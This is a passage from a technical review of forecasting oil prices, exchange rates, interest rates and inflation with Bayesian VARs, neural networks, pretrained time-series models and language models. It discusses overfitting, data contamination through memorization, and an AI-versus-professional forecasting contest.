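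For the REER, the Bayesian model had the lowest 24-month RMSE for Canada, France and Italy, at 2.97, 1.46 and 1.69 index points. For Japan, its RMSE was 17.37. The published error measures together imply that it forecast an average index of about 92, while the actual index averaged about 75. The yen's average since 1995 was 119, so the model seems to have forecast a move back toward the average, as it did for oil, but the yen kept falling while the oil price did move back.

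Sengupta and colleagues report that their model's 24-month advantage over the VAR without shrinkage is significant in all seven countries under Diebold-Mariano tests. But the tests use errors along single forecast paths and don't account for the correlation between one month's error and the next, so they can't show that the advantage would recur from another forecast origin.

### Why the deep networks did badly

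Sengupta and colleagues blame the short sample, because networks with many weights fit the chance events of a few hundred months and repeat them in the forecast. Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025), in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, give the same explanation for a similar result. On only 93 quarters of Indian data, from 2000 to early 2023, their tree-based models forecast inflation more accurately than both linear regressions and neural networks.

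But overfitting can't explain every failure in the G7 results. The recurrent network, which reads a series one month at a time and carries a summary forward, had errors of 41 to 74 index points in its 24-month REER forecasts. Its errors imply that it forecast a REER of about 34 for all seven countries, although the actual indices averaged between 75 and 108. It also forecast an oil price of about $31 whichever country's data it used.

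This network had not learned the level of the series, whereas an overfitted network usually follows its past data too closely. A likely cause is the set-up, such as training that stopped too early or data left on different scales, and a better set-up might have given very different results.

Yet the same network had the lowest 24-month error for short-term interest rates in five of the seven countries. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, while many competing forecasts stayed near the very low levels of early 2022. Any forecast stuck at a modest positive rate was closer to the outcome than those were.

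N-BEATS, by contrast, beat the no-change forecast for oil in all seven cases at 24 months and in five of seven at 12 months. The six designs, run on 327 months of data, varied widely in forecast quality, so the results don't show that networks as a class are useless on monthly data. But a forecaster in March 2022 had no reliable way to tell which design would work.

### Small networks for Brazil, Russia, India and China

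Two related studies use much smaller networks, and both include a no-change forecast among the rivals. Sengupta, Chakraborty and Singh (2024), in *Forecasting CPI inflation under economic policy and geopolitical uncertainties*, forecast year-on-year inflation in Brazil, Russia, India and China with a method they call FEWNet. It works in four steps:

1. A wavelet transform splits past inflation into a smooth series and several "detail" series. It separates averages of neighbouring months from the deviations around them, then repeats the split on the averages.
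2. Two statistical filters extract the trend and the cycle from inflation and from indices of policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk.
3. A small network with one hidden layer of 2 to 11 units forecasts each wavelet series, using its own past values and the filtered series.
4. The sum of these forecasts is the forecast of inflation.

The idea is that several simple series are easier to learn than one complicated series. The paper proves that this approach fits the estimation data at least as well as a single network of the same kind, but states that the proof doesn't guarantee better forecasts of new data.

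The data run from January 2003 to November 2021. The 12-month test covers December 2020 to November 2021, and the 24-month test starts a year earlier. Each test again covers a single forecast path. The table gives Theil's U at 12 months, calculated from the published RMSEs.

| Model | Brazil | Russia | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEWNet | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Autoregression | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 0.52 |
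| Random walk with drift | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Single small network | 0.54 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.27 |
| N-BEATS | 0.71 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| Temporal fusion transformer (a large network) | 1.31 | 1.81 | 1.69 | 1.34 |

FEWNet's best result is for Brazil, where inflation rose from 4.3 to 10.7 percent during the test year. An autoregression did nearly as well as FEWNet for Russia, a random walk with drift did nearly as well for India, and the no-change forecast beat FEWNet for China. At 24 months, FEWNet had the lowest errors of all the models for Brazil and India, so its U was below 1 for both countries. An autoregression was better for Russia, and N-BEATS and two other methods were better for China.

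The transformer and the single small network were mostly less accurate than the no-change forecast, which supports the view that short samples are hard for networks. The successes for Brazil and Russia are not independent, because inflation rose in many countries at once in 2021.

*Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory* (Besher, Panja and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the dollar exchange rates of the same four countries. Its method, NARFIMA, first fits a linear model with long memory, in which shocks fade very slowly. A small neural network then uses past exchange rates, the linear model's past errors and several economic indicators, including oil price growth and interest-rate differences, to make a forecast. The final forecast is the average from 1,000 such networks, each trained from different random starting weights. Averaging removes the error due to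 the starting weights.

The long-memory stage may not suit exchange rates. Its key parameter, d, is 1 for a random walk, but this type of model allows only values below 0.5. All 24 published estimates lie between 0.489 and 0.499, which suggests that they would have been higher without this limit.

The data run from January 1997 to October 2023. Every test ends in that final month, so the 12-month test starts in November 2022 and the 24-month test in November 2021. The benchmarks were a no-change forecast and 15 other models. The table shows which model ranked first.

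| Currency against the dollar | Most accurate model, 12 months | Most accurate model, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian real | NARFIMA | NARFIMA |
| Russian rouble | NARFIMA | NARFIMA |
| Indian rupee | No change | A simple linear network (NLinear) |
| Chinese yuan | ARIMA with economic indicators | NARFIMA |

NARFIMA beat the no-change forecast (U below 1) for two of the four currencies at 12 months and at least three at 24 months. No model beat it for the rupee at 12 months. Besher and colleagues say the rupee's movements are close to linear, which leaves a neural network little to add.

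Their shortest test consists of a single one-month-ahead forecast, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. NARFIMA's error for the Brazilian real was 0.002 reais, against 0.117 for the no-change forecast, a U of 0.02. The real's average monthly change in the estimation data was about 0.08 reais, some 40 times NARFIMA's error, and no method regularly forecasts a currency that closely. The 12- and 24-month windows contain more months, but each still has only one forecast origin.

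### Pretrained models

Developers of pretrained time-series models deal with the shortage of data by training one large network on a huge collection of series, such as electricity demand, retail sales and web traffic. A forecaster then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without further training. Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai are examples of these models.

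Chronos, for instance, rescales each series, sorts its values into several thousand bins and predicts the next bin from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Repeating this prediction for 24 months produces a two-year path, and generating many paths gives a range of outcomes.

Using a pretrained model on a short monthly series resembles shrinkage. The Bayesian VAR starts from a prior that every series is a random walk, and the data move the estimates away from it. A pretrained model starts from the typical behaviour of the series in its training collection. That helps only if oil prices and exchange rates behave like those series. Web traffic, for example, has weekly and yearly patterns that exchange rates lack.

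*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) compared several pretrained time-series models with Bayesian VARs and factor models on monthly US data. The pretrained models had no consistent advantage.

General language models can also forecast. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, asked Google's PaLM for US inflation forecasts as of various dates from 2019 to 2023. The model's squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. However, the model had been trained on text from much of that period.

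### Contamination

A test is contaminated when the model's training data covers the test period. A language model trained on text from 2023 has been exposed to many articles stating that US inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. If someone asks it to forecast that figure as of January 2022, it may give an accurate answer by reproducing what those articles reported.

Even occasional recall can produce an impressive U. Suppose that a model has no forecasting skill and repeats the latest value, except on a share m of the dates, where it remembers the outcome exactly. Its squared error is then 1 − m times that of the no-change forecast, so:

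U = √(1 − m)

A pretrained model that has memorized one outcome in ten gets a U of 0.95, and one that has memorized one in five gets 0.89. These scores are similar to some of the better results from decades of research on forecasting oil prices.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact past values of major economic indicators, and still used them when told to ignore information after a cut-off date. Hiding names and dates did little to prevent this, because the models could often work out from context what had been hidden.

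Time-series models can have the same problem even when they are trained without text, because their developers may have used public economic data that include the test series. Related series can also cause it. Training a model on data to 2023, including the 2021 and 2022 inflation surges in dozens of countries, helps it forecast Canadian inflation from January 2021 even if no Canadian series was in the training data. The networks in the G7 study don't have this problem because their training data ended before the test began.

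A test free of leakage from the training data can use only forecast origins after those data end, so evidence at long horizons accumulates very slowly. If a model's training data end in December 2025, its first such 12-month forecast can be checked in December 2026 and its first 24-month forecast in December 2027. By then its developers will probably have replaced it, and a single origin would be weak evidence. Researchers can instead train a separate model for each past origin on data from before that date, but this takes a lot of computation and leaves less data for the early origins.

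Forecasting contests avoid contamination by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professional forecasters on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

Answering contest questions is a different task from forecasting the oil price two years ahead. The questions ask how likely an event is, usually within weeks or months, and forecasters can improve their answers a lot by searching the news thoroughly. The contest also compares AI systems with people, while Theil's U compares a model with a no-change forecast. Good results on event questions suggest that AI systems can weigh current evidence well, which might help with forecasting inflation over the next few months, but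 they don't provide a value of U for oil, inflation or exchange rates at 12 or 24 months.
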